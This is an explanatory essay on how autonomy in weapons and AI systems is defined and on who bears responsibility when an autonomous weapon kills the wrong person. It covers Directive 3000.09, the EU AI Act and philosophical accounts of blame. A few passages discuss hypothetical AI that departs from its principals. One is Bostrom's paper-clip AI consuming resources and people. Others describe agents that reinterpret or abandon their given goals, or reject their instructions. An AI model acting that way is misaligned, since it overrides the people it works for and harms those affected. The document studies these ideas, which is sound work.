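# Defining autonomy in AI systems and assigning responsibility for what they do

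## Autonomy, responsibility and the people involved

An autonomous system is a machine or piece of software that carries out a task on its own once a person has switched it on. Robot vacuum cleaners and some weapons both qualify, but governments argue most about the weapons. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Selecting a target means determining which object or person to attack, and engaging it means applying force to it. Neither requires the machine to deliberate, because its software compares sensor data with a stored description called a target profile, such as a shape or a heat signature, and the weapon attacks when it finds a match.

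States have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2013, and through a CCW Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) since 2017. For nearly all of that time they had no common definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) still found none in use in international forums in March 2026. The GGE adopted a characterization by consensus on 4 September 2026, but Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that it leaves key questions unresolved.

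A definition of autonomy determines which weapons a rule covers, but it doesn't settle who should answer when a weapon kills the wrong person. "Responsible" has at least as many meanings as "autonomous", so it helps to clarify each word separately before combining them.

### What "autonomous" can refer to

Writers on autonomy used to rank machines by "levels of autonomy". Their scales rarely matched, and in 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, dropped the idea. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a working paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, explains why no single scale could have worked. People use "autonomy" for three different things: the human's role in relation to the machine, the machine's complexity, and the task handed over to it. A system can rank high on one and low on another.

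The loop terms describe the human's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part in the engagement after activation.

Scharre and Horowitz count a weapon as having a human in the loop if a person chose its specific target, even if the approval came well before the explosion and nobody steered the weapon afterwards. The German Zaunkönig torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres and then steered itself toward the noise of a ship's propeller. It had a human in the loop by their definition, because the submarine's crew had already found the ship and decided to sink it. They treat a modern air-to-air missile the same way, even when the pilot cannot recall it after firing.

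Aegis, the US Navy's air and missile defence system, has a mode that puts the human on the loop. Missiles can arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot, so the system fires according to rules people programmed beforehand, while operators watch and can halt it. However, the operators may be too late to prevent a mistaken shot and able only to prevent further ones.

The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that flies around an area until it finds something to attack. It searches for enemy radars and dives into one that fits its parameters. The people who launch a Harpy know what class of target it will attack, but not which radar, and they cannot monitor it or call it off. Although they are out of the loop, they still have a part in the attack because they chose to launch the weapon and chose where to launch it.

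In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz could find no other loitering munition in service, and they held that autonomous weapons mostly did not exist yet. That judgement is now out of date. In a July 2026 Just Security article, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Noah Tan points to the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous.

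People also often use "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" to rank machines by complexity, as three thermostats from Scharre and Horowitz's examples show. A mechanical thermostat is automatic because it has one simple physical response to the temperature. A programmable thermostat is automated because it follows more elaborate rules. Some people reserve "autonomous" for something like the Nest "learning thermostat", or a robot that has taught itself to walk, because nobody can predict its behaviour by inspecting its code. The boundaries are vague, so two engineers can agree on exactly how a machine works and still disagree about which word fits it.

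A machine's place on this scale is a poor guide to the human's role. A landmine is a very simple weapon, but no human is in the loop once it is armed. A targeting program that uses the most advanced machine learning available may do nothing until a person presses a button. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon classifies these weapons mainly by what the operator does in selecting and engaging targets, not by how sophisticated the technology is.

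A landmine and a toaster are both simple mechanical devices that run without a human in the loop. They differ in the task they perform, which is why Scharre and Horowitz think it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming what it does by itself. Their example is the autonomous car, which drives from one place to another while its owner still picks the destination.

An attack involves finding and tracking possible targets, identifying them, choosing which to attack and in what order, aiming, timing the shot, homing in and setting off the explosive. People can hand over some of these tasks to machines and keep others. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) therefore treats autonomy for mobility and autonomy for targeting as separate functions.

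Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, shows that a weapon can navigate autonomously while people make the final choice of targets. According to Just Security, each quadcopter could adjust its own flight path after losing the pilot's radio signal. Its software could also identify and prioritize targets, but operators still selected the final target groups by hand. The reverse is also possible, since a gun turret fixed to a wall doesn't navigate but could still select and engage targets within range.

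### What "responsible" can refer to

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a sea captain to show how many meanings the word "responsible" can have. Deborah Johnson reprints and explains the story in *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. On his last voyage he drank heavily night after night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, although he insisted that the winter storms were responsible. Doctors judged him sane and so responsible for his actions, and the courts held him responsible for criminal negligence and for the loss of life and property.

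Hart used the example of a ship's captain to distinguish four senses of responsibility. Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a position, which the captain had before he left port. Causal responsibility means only bringing something about, so a storm or a drone can have it. Liability is what the law imposes afterwards, such as a duty to pay damages. Capacity responsibility is the ability to understand and control one's own behaviour, which the doctors found in the captain and which a small child lacks.

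Moral blame draws on several of these but is distinct from each. On Johnson's account, a person is typically blameworthy if they could understand and control their behaviour, did something they were not supposed to do, and thereby caused harm. A night guard at a bank who forgets to check a door, and so lets in a burglar, meets all of these conditions. A driver who has a heart attack, runs a stop sign and crashes has caused the crash but is probably not to blame for it. Someone can also be liable without being to blame. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe.

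Some of these senses concern what people must do in advance, and others what they must answer for later. An army can set clear duties for everyone involved and still not know whom to blame when something goes wrong. The distinction runs through debates on weapons law. SIPRI's *Retaining Human Responsibility in Development and Use of AWS* (2022) separates a forward-looking perspective, which covers the conduct that the law of war requires of states and individuals, from a backward-looking one, which covers who answers for violations and with what consequences. According to the report, the GGE had mainly discussed the forward-looking perspective.

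Philosophers usually treat control and knowledge as conditions for blame. The control condition is that the person acted freely enough, and the knowledge (or "epistemic") condition is that they were aware of what they were doing and what might follow. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without Consciousness*, finds a closely related pair at the core of Hart's book, the capacity to grasp the relevant considerations and the capacity to direct one's own behaviour, and traces the idea back at least to Aristotle. But having a capacity is different from using it. A sane commander with both capacities may still not have known what a particular weapon was about to do.

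Ignorance can excuse even a person who plainly caused harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. Another entry, *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), describes a similar case. John presses a button on the wall of a fitness centre and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. John seems to have an excuse if he thought the button was a light switch. But if he made that mistake because he never read the warning sign above the button, most philosophers would say that the excuse fails, or at least does not clear him completely, since his ignorance was his own fault.

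They disagree about how much John must have foreseen. Some hold that he is to blame for the broken arm only if he believed this kind of injury might result. Others think it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt. Many writers ask what a person could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not they actually did. The choice of test matters a lot for autonomous weapons, because the person who activates one may not know exactly what or whom it will strike, or where, or when. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when such a machine causes harm that seems to call for blame but no person can fairly be blamed.

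### Who decides what, and when

A soldier with a rifle often picks the target and fires within a few seconds. With an autonomous weapon, more people make those decisions over a longer time. According to SIPRI, several people set the targeting parameters at points between the weapon's design and its activation, and the software then applies force in response to its surroundings rather than to a direct command.

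| | Who they are | What they decide | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Those who design, train, build or supply the system | What the sensors can detect, which target profiles the software can match, what the weapon does if it loses contact | Long before use, and again with each software update |
| Commanders | Superiors who authorise the system's use and have authority over its operators | Whether to use this weapon in this attack, against what, over what area and for how long | During planning, up to the order to launch, and afterwards if they can still call it off |
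| Operators | Those who activate, supervise or direct the system in use | The final settings, the moment of activation, whether to intervene | From preparation for launch until the weapon stops or contact ends |
| States | Governments, acting through their armed forces and other agents | Whether to acquire and field the weapon, and what legal review, training and rules govern its use | Before any fighting and throughout it |

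These roles are not always so clearly divided in practice. Planners and staff officers may choose the targets that a commander then approves, and in a small unit one person may both authorise and operate the weapon. SIPRI uses the word "user" for operators and commanders together. The U.S. Department of Defense asks people who authorise the use of these weapons, direct their use or operate them to do so with appropriate care, without assuming that these are always different people.

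Unlike the rest, states belong in the table because they have legal obligations of their own, although they can act only through people. Under international law, a state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of those obligations. It can then owe reparation, though it cannot be imprisoned as a commander can.

### The scattered formation

Suppose a brigade's staff pick out a formation of ten enemy tanks from aerial reconnaissance. The commander approves an attack, and operators send a swarm of drones. Twenty minutes later, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The drones search the area for tanks, and one drone destroys a farm vehicle and kills its driver.

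The scattered formation comes from Tan's article in Just Security, where Tan asks whether a swarm in that position should have authority to look for the individual tanks. The rest is invented, including the number of tanks, the farm vehicle and the driver's death.

The story leaves several facts open. An operator might have seen the drones begin their search and called them back, but only if the radio link was working. Someone in the brigade may have set the drones to search if the formation broke up, or the developers may have made that the default. The search area may have been an empty plain or a valley full of farms. The developers' tests may have shown that the software sometimes mistakes farm vehicles for tanks, in which case it matters whether anyone told the brigade.

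## Deciding whether choosing among options makes a system autonomous

In the story of the scattered formation, one could say that the drone chose the farm vehicle. Its software matched the vehicle to a target profile and the drone attacked, with no person intervening. That is enough for thin definitions of autonomy, which require only that a system select an action from its inputs without a person intervening. Thick definitions also require a further ability, such as learning, planning or setting its own goals. The same weapon can therefore be autonomous by a thin definition but not by a thick one, which can confuse an argument about blame if it switches between the two meanings.

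### Definitions that ask for very little

Rules for civilian AI come close to the thin view. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that can affect its surroundings. It adds in a separate sentence that AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses nearly the same wording but includes autonomy in the definition itself, describing an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Under the Act, a system must therefore have some autonomy to count as an AI system.

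A system needs very little autonomy to meet the autonomy requirement in the EU AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The Commission interprets the phrase "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" in the Act's preamble as excluding only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A system still qualifies if a person types in every input, as long as nobody controls or exactly specifies the output. Software that only makes recommendations to a person also qualifies.

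Almost every system passes the autonomy test, so most of those excluded fail the inference test instead. The preamble rules out systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The Commission's examples of excluded systems include a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by a fixed formula, and a forecast that takes last week's average temperature as tomorrow's. A spam filter that has learned from labelled emails, by contrast, is an AI system. The boundary is not clear-cut, since early medical expert systems count as AI because they draw logical conclusions from knowledge that doctors supplied, while the chess program is excluded even though it also works out the consequences of rules that people wrote.

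The Commission admits that nobody can apply the definition mechanically, and its guidelines do not bind the courts. A wide definition also does less harm in the AI Act than it might elsewhere. The Act attaches its duties to particular risks, and the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under it at all. A treaty that banned every autonomous weapon would have no such filter, so far more would depend on the word "autonomous". (The Act itself does not cover systems that serve exclusively military purposes.)

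### The landmine objection

A mechanical thermostat does not make inferences in the Commission's sense, but it turns on the heating without a person's approval. A landmine likewise explodes without approval. If selecting an action from inputs is enough for autonomy, both are autonomous, and many people think this shows that the thin view leaves out whatever made autonomy interesting.

In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Bellaby (2021) sets the threshold for autonomy well above what a landmine can do. He classifies South Korea's armed sentry robot, Israel's Iron Dome, and the Phalanx, a gun that defends warships against missiles, as automatic rather than autonomous. In his view, these weapons respond to a simple stimulus, such as someone crossing a line, without first evaluating whether to shoot.

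Defenders of a thin definition can reply that its purpose is to mark where human choice ends, not to describe a mind. However crude a mine's mechanism is, nobody chooses the moment it kills someone, and the soldier who laid it has no chance to see who is coming. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines similarly defines them by what sets them off, namely the presence, proximity or contact of a person. A Defense Science Board briefing also lists the idea that autonomy provides "independent thought and action" among common misperceptions.

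The phrase "where human choice ends" needs care, though, because people chose how much weight would set off the mine and which path to bury it under. *The Fallacy of Autonomous AI*, a 2024 conference paper, makes a similar objection to the word "autonomous". It treats supposedly autonomous machines as extensions of human cognition, because they run on written code, and concludes that the label hides the people behind them. A defender of the thin view can accept all of this about the code, and should claim only that human choice about particular victims ends when the soldier walks away from the mine.

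So the landmine objection shows that the thin view leaves out how precisely people can predict what will trigger a weapon, though it does not refute the view. A soldier can say exactly what will set off a mine, while the developers of a drone's image-recognition software may be unable to say exactly what it will classify as a tank. A commander deciding whether to use either weapon needs to know about this difference, but the thin definition puts both weapons in the same class. Several of the thicker conditions can be understood as attempts to capture the difference.

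### Planning, learning and changing unprompted

The Defense Science Board used a thinner definition of autonomy in 2012 than in 2016. Bornstein's *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2015) quotes the 2012 definition, under which autonomy enables some action of a system to be "automatic or, within specified boundaries 'self-governing.'" The Defense Science Board (2016) holds that a system whose rules permit no deviation is automated but not autonomous. To be autonomous, it must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action" in pursuit of its goals, using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. Bellaby quotes almost the same wording from the Pentagon's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap*.

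Composing a course of action is more demanding than selecting one. A Harpy, the loitering munition that searches for enemy radars, can attack one radar rather than another by following a fixed routine. A future system ordered to silence an air-defence battery might compose a plan to send a decoy, wait for the radar to switch on and then attack from the north. The Harpy's commander might not have chosen which radar it attacked. The future system's commander would have chosen the battery, but would find it much harder to predict how the attack would unfold.

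The Board's contrast with rules that permit no deviation is less helpful, because all software follows its instructions, including software that plans. The Commission's chess program never departs from its code, yet it can produce a sequence of moves that its programmer never considered, so whether it "deviates" depends on whether one looks at the code or at the moves. The Board's examples are also broader than its definition. They include tools that spot fraudulent card payments within 10 milliseconds, which could work by sorting payments without planning anything.

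The Board and the European Commission would probably disagree about some ordinary programs. The chess program composes and selects among lines of play, at least in a narrow sense, but it is not an AI system under the EU guidelines, while a spam filter is one even though it composes nothing. The Board also qualified its own definition. It conceded that, strictly speaking, neither machines nor people are ever fully autonomous, so it sometimes preferred the term "autonomous capabilities".

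Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, ties autonomy to learning. According to *Russell Norvig Chapter 02*, a reader's notes on the book, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perceptions and learning. A robot vacuum cleaner that starts in the kitchen is autonomous in that respect if it learned from experience that the kitchen is usually the dirtiest room, but not if its designer told it to start there. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County also say that an agent needs enough built-in knowledge to perform minimally before it can improve.

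It is hard to say how this applies to a weapon with a trained image classifier that its developers freeze before delivery. Nobody wrote down the classifier's rule for recognising a tank, so its behaviour comes from experience of a kind. But the developers chose that experience through the training images, and the weapon learns nothing from the battlefield. EU law avoids the problem by making adaptiveness optional, so a system can count as AI whether or not it keeps learning after deployment.

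Learning would be a bad test for deciding which weapons to regulate, because a munition with fixed rules could kill without anyone's approval and still not be covered. Knowing whether a weapon learns is more useful to the people who test it, because if it keeps learning in service, earlier test results may no longer describe how it behaves.

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) defines autonomy by a third condition, the ability to change state without a stimulus. Autonomy is one of the paper's three criteria for being an agent. The others are interactivity (changing state in response to a stimulus) and adaptability (changing the rules by which the state changes). All three depend on what the paper calls a level of abstraction, the set of features an observer has chosen to look at.

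Taken alone, their autonomy condition is easy to meet. A mechanical thermostat fails it because it changes only when the temperature does, but adding a clock that lowers the setting at ten every night is enough to make it pass. A landmine with a timer that makes it self-destruct after thirty days also passes. The result also depends on the level of abstraction, since someone who could see the clock mechanism might describe each tick as the stimulus for the next change.

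*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* uses this dependence on the observer to argue against Floridi and Sanders. A user sees only what an artificial agent does, while its designer can also see the table of rules that controls it. The paper argues that if the agent cannot modify that table, it is not a moral agent from the designer's point of view, and the designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. Full responsibility seems too strong for the designer of a weapon, because a commander may have used it against the designer's instructions. But the paper is right that the engineer who built a machine may be able to predict behaviour that surprises its user.

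### Measuring autonomy in bits

Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues, in a working paper for the Santa Fe Institute, proposed a way to put a number on autonomy. They divide the world into a system and its environment and follow both over a series of steps. Their question is how much the system's present state tells an observer about its next state, once the observer already knows what the environment has been doing. If the environment accounts for everything, the system has no autonomy. In symbols,

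A = I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ | Eₙ)

Here Sₙ is the state of the system at step n, and Eₙ is the state of the environment at that step or, in the fuller version, its whole history up to that step. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the vertical bar means "given". Mutual information is measured in bits, and learning how a fair coin landed provides one bit.

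A simple thermostat turns a heater on after a cold reading and off after a warm one. In this example, its sensor is outdoors, so the heater cannot affect the readings. Anyone who knows the latest reading can predict whether the heater will be on next. Also knowing the heater's present state does not improve the prediction, so A is 0 bits.

The result would be different if the observer ignored the environment. Suppose cold and warm readings are equally common, and nine times out of ten the next reading is the same as the last. An observer who sees only the heater can then predict it fairly well, since cold spells tend to last. The mutual information between the heater's present and next states is about 0.53 bits, all of it due to the weather.

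A thermostat with a memory could turn the heater on below 18 degrees, turn it off above 22, and leave it as it was in between. Suppose each reading is cold a quarter of the time, warm a quarter of the time and in between half the time, independently of the one before. After a cold or warm reading, the heater's present state still makes no difference to its next state. After an in-between reading, the next state is the same as the present one, which is equally likely to be on or off, so knowing the present state gives one bit of information about the next. In-between readings occur half the time, so A is ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits.

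This half a bit shrinks as the observer learns more about the past. Given the last two readings, the observer is in doubt only when both were in between, which happens a quarter of the time, so A drops to 0.25 bits. Each further reading halves it again. Given the whole history, A is zero, because the thermostat stores only its last clearly cold or clearly warm reading. *Autonomy* (Bertschinger, 2009) reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory, but by this measure a memory that only stores the environment's past gives a system no autonomy once the observer knows that past.

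A timer that switches between two settings at every step, regardless of temperature, scores higher. An observer can predict its next setting from its present one, but not from any record of the weather. The present setting therefore gives one full bit of information, as long as the observer doesn't already know which setting the timer started on.

The measure cannot settle on its own how to divide the credit between a system and its environment. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) gives an equation that makes this visible:

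A* + nC = A + I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Eₙ)

A* is the mutual information between the system's consecutive states when the observer ignores the environment, and nC is the information the environment adds for an observer who already knows the system's state. For the thermostat with a memory, both sides come to 1 bit when only the latest reading is used, which is all the information needed to know whether the heater will be on. The thermostat behaves the same way however that bit is divided, but its share depends on whether it or the environment is credited first. If the environment is credited first, as on the right, it gets 0.5 bits and the thermostat gets the other 0.5. If the thermostat is credited first, it gets only about 0.19 bits, and the environment gets the remaining 0.81.

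Ay and colleagues recommend conditioning on the environment when the system cannot influence it, and leaving the environment out when the system controls it completely. A thermostat that heats the room where its sensor hangs falls between these cases, as do most weapons, since they change the battlefield that their sensors then observe. Ay and colleagues acknowledge that this raises the question of "the attribution of control, i.e., the responsibility for observed effects". This is causal responsibility, which storms and drones can have.

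The measure also gives some odd results. A bedside lamp with a single button that flips it on or off can score higher than either thermostat. If someone presses the button or doesn't, at random, at each step, you can't predict whether the lamp will be lit next from its present state alone or from the button alone. Together they determine the result, so A* is zero and A is a full bit. *The Information Theory of Individuality* uses the same pattern, the logical function XOR, as its standard example of joint influence. A high score indicates that a machine's behaviour depends on what is inside it as well as on its surroundings, which is useful to people who have to predict what a weapon will do. But it is no more evidence that the weapon deserves blame than that the lamp does.

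### Setting ends and acting for reasons

Philosophers in the Kantian tradition mean something much more demanding by autonomy than engineers do. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls the engineers' notion "oddly weak". When engineers call a self-driving car autonomous, they mean that it can work out for itself how to drive safely and efficiently to a destination, but they have already set that goal. Kant defined autonomy as the capacity to "give oneself the law", which Totschnig explains as deciding for oneself one's goal or principle of action. By this definition, a person who chooses to devote their life to justice is autonomous, while a machine with a fixed goal is not, however cleverly it pursues that goal.

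The Harpy fails this test. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog in 2022, describes such weapons as mechanically but not morally autonomous, because they "inherit their goals from us". Installing a random-number generator to pick new goals would not make them morally autonomous. Kantians hold that an autonomous choice must have a rational basis, which a random switch lacks.

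Many writers on the long-term risks of AI have thought that no machine could pass this test, for reasons Totschnig calls the finality argument. On this argument, a rational agent judges every possible action by how well it serves the agent's final goal. Replacing that goal would make the original goal less likely to be achieved, so by its own standard the agent should never replace it. Nick Bostrom's well-known example is an AI that keeps making paper clips until it has used up the universe.

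Totschnig's main objection is that what a goal means to an agent depends on how the agent understands the world. Suppose the paper-clip AI has consumed all the paper and all the people who might use paper clips. It is then unclear whether a bent piece of wire still counts as a paper clip. As the agent learns more, its understanding of its goal will probably shift. Similarly, a weapon ordered to attack enemy soldiers might learn enough to reconsider whether a soldier trying to surrender is still the kind of target its commander meant. But reinterpreting an order is different from giving it up. To show that an agent could give up its goal, Totschnig needs a further claim, which he also defends, that learning can change whether an agent regards its goal as valid at all. He argues only that full autonomy is possible in principle, not that anyone can build it today.

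Armies have little reason to want an AI that can reflect on its instructions. Bellaby points out that such an AI could also disagree with those instructions, which would make it too unpredictable to be useful as a weapon.

Another demanding condition is the ability to act for reasons. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that it would be wrong to deploy autonomous weapons even if they made moral decisions as well as people do, because they could not make them for the right reasons. This summary of their argument comes from the abstract of *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply that disputes it. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins restate the basis for the argument, which is that acting for a reason, on the most plausible accounts, requires mental states such as beliefs and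 desires, and these probably require consciousness. On this view, a machine without such mental states has no reasons of its own.

Skerker and colleagues admit that the last part of that conclusion is a problem for the objection. If a weapon cannot act for the right reasons, it cannot kill out of hatred or revenge either, so an army whose soldiers often kill for those motives might improve by replacing them with such weapons. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) develops this reply, arguing that soldiers are likely but not certain to act for the right reasons, so it may be better to send weapons that cannot act for the wrong ones.

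The objection looks even stranger when applied to landmines. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it. A "smart" mine that could recognise soldiers and spare children would, in a sense, choose whom to kill, but without having reasons. The objection therefore counts against the smart mine but not the ordinary one, yet few parents living near a minefield would prefer the ordinary one. So the lack of reasons is at most one consideration among several.

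Skerker and colleagues wrote that even the most optimistic AI researchers thought machines with the necessary mental states were decades away. That estimate predates today's language-model agents, which take an instruction in ordinary language and carry it out in many steps, such as searching the web and running code. An agent like this can write out reasons for each step. Better performance alone wouldn't show whether the agent has beliefs and desires that those words express.

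### Four systems compared

The table applies each test to an ordinary landmine, a mechanical thermostat, a Harpy and a language-model agent that works without stopping for approval. The entries are judgements, because most of these definitions were not written with all four systems in mind.

| Test | Landmine | Thermostat | Harpy | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on its inputs without a person intervening | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
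| Fits the EU definition of an AI system, leaving aside the military exemption | No | No | Only if its software infers, and doesn't just apply rules that people wrote | Yes |
| Composes and selects courses of action | No | No | Selects a target, but does not clearly compose a plan | Yes, when it plans its own steps |
| Learns beyond built-in knowledge | No | No, though "learning" models do | No, if its parameters are fixed | Partly: it learns in training and can use what it finds during a task |
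| Changes state without outside stimulus | No, unless it has a timer | No, unless it has a clock | Yes, if it follows a search pattern while detecting nothing | Yes, once a task is under way |
| Has autonomy in bits, given the environment's full history | 0 | 0, or more with a timer | Probably above 0 if it keeps its own place in a search pattern | Probably above 0 if it picks some words at random and then builds on them |
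| Sets or revises its own ends | No | No | No | It sets intermediate goals; whether it can set final ones is disputed |
| Acts for reasons | No | No | No | Disputed |

The language-model agent meets more of these conditions than the Harpy does, even if it is only booking a hotel. The Harpy carries a warhead and nobody can recall it, yet its results beyond the thin test are mostly doubtful or negative. Thick autonomy is therefore a poor guide to danger. A regulator who wants to know which systems can kill without further human approval should use the thin test and specify the task as selecting and engaging targets. The rows on planning and learning are more useful to people who test weapons. The last two rows matter mainly to someone who proposes to blame the machine itself.

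The entries for the language-model agent also depend on how people set it up. The agent fails even the thin test for any action that a person must approve. Scales of agent autonomy are meant to grade such differences in setup.

### From "it chose" to "it is to blame"

Suppose that after the driver's death, an officer in the brigade argues that the drone was autonomous and that autonomous agents answer for their own choices. The officer concludes that the drone must answer for destroying the farm vehicle and that the brigade need not.

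The first premise is true in the thin sense of "autonomous", since the drone picked the vehicle without anyone intervening. The second is plausible for an adult who can weigh reasons and decide what to pursue, but false of thermostats, which are also autonomous in the thin sense. The officer's argument commits the fallacy of equivocation, because it works only if "autonomous" means the same thing in both premises, and no single meaning makes both true of the drone.

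Bellaby warns that complex machine learning gives people the impression that a weapon makes its own decisions, which creates the illusion that its operators are not responsible for the harm. He distinguishes weapons that merely act autonomously from an AI that possesses autonomy, meaning that it can reflect on its instructions and reject them. He argues that people remain responsible for what today's weapons do, because only an AI of the second kind could take that responsibility away from them.

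Bellaby is right that a drone cannot be to blame, but that alone does not support his conclusion that somebody else is. By his own account, the people behind such a weapon may be unable to control its decision or reasonably predict it, and philosophers usually require control and knowledge for blame. He replies that the machine can act only within its programming. That is true, and it helps to show that the developers caused the result, but it doesn't show that they could have foreseen it.

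Arguments that nobody is responsible can also rest on an equivocation. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons leave nobody whom we could justly hold responsible. Skerker and colleagues raise a difficulty of this kind for his argument. They doubt that a machine's decision could break the moral connection between the person who launched it and the person it killed, unless the machine were a full moral agent. But a full moral agent could bear responsibility itself, so there would be no gap. Anyone who says that the machine's choice breaks the connection between the commander and the victim has to explain what kind of choice could do that without also making the machine responsible.

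One can argue for a responsibility gap without equivocating by making no claims about the machine's mind. The premises would be that nobody chose the farm vehicle, that nobody could have stopped the drone in time, and that nobody knew, or should have known, that it might attack something of that kind. Since a person is to blame only if they had enough control and enough knowledge, it would follow that nobody is to blame. Thin autonomy supports only the first premise. The claims about control and knowledge need evidence that no definition of autonomy can supply, such as whether the radio link was working, what the developers' tests had shown and who had heard about the results.

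A simple way to test a defence of the brigade is to imagine that the weapon was a landmine instead of a drone. An officer who mines a farm track cannot escape blame for a farmer's death by pointing out that the mine went off by itself. A better excuse would be that reliable reports had described the area as abandoned, which concerns what the officer knew. If a defence sounds absurd for a mine, it can work for the drone only because the two differ in some way, and whoever offers it should say how. An unforeseeable error by the drone's software might be such a difference, but the lack of human intervention cannot be, because it is true of both.

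The mistake also occurs in the opposite direction. A government might say that it has no autonomous weapons because none of its weapons truly understands or decides anything, and conclude that it has nothing to regulate. Britain once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent, a standard that a Harpy would not meet. Under a definition like that, the government's claim may be accurate even if it has a weapon that searches for a radar no person selected and that cannot be recalled.

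## Classifying a weapon under United States policy

The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on who selects the targets, whereas Britain's old definition depended on what the machine could understand. A Harpy would therefore count as autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, however little it understands. The policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it again by 3 September, but in early December the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version.

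The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) does not apply to some systems, including mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities, so they have no class under it. A landmine therefore passes the thin test for autonomy but is not an autonomous weapon under the directive. The directive also binds only the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, points out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones.

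### The three classes

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage ..." without further intervention by an operator. This includes operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems, whose operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but which do not need anyone's approval to fire. Aegis is therefore autonomous when its crew only supervises, even though the crew can halt it.

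A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still, by itself, find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in on the target. Under the directive, a target is selected only once it is identified "for engagement", so software that outlines fifteen tanks on a screen has not selected any of them, as long as the operator decides which to attack.

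Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. They count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, will detect only what the operator selected. A missile fired at a lone warship in open sea should qualify, but the same missile might not if fired into a crowded strait.

These definitions classify a weapon as autonomous based on what it can do, but as semi-autonomous based on what people intend it to do. A drone that can choose its own targets therefore fits both definitions if the army that owns it always has an operator choose them.

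### How specific a target group must be

An operator can select a specific target group, meaning "a discrete group of potential targets", instead of picking out each target individually. The directive's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class of targets or a type, such as one model of tank, does not count.

Without that exclusion, the semi-autonomous class would have almost no limits. An operator could select "enemy radars" as a group, launch a Harpy and call it semi-autonomous. But the exclusion rules out only the broadest groups. "The vehicles now parked in that depot" is probably a specific target group, and "any armoured vehicle" is not. "Any armoured vehicle that enters this valley before dark" is limited in space and time, but nobody knows in advance which vehicles it will include. Tan complains in Just Security that the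 Pentagon has never made clear how tightly bounded a group must be.

### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Among other things, they must verify that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operators intended, that its design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

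Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt if they protect bases, crewed platforms, or uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and fire only at materiel (equipment, not people). For bases and crewed platforms, the attack must also be too urgent or too large to handle otherwise, as when Aegis defends a ship against a volley of missiles. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of electronic attack, are exempt too. Exempt weapons must still go through testing, legal review and the Pentagon's ordinary procurement process.

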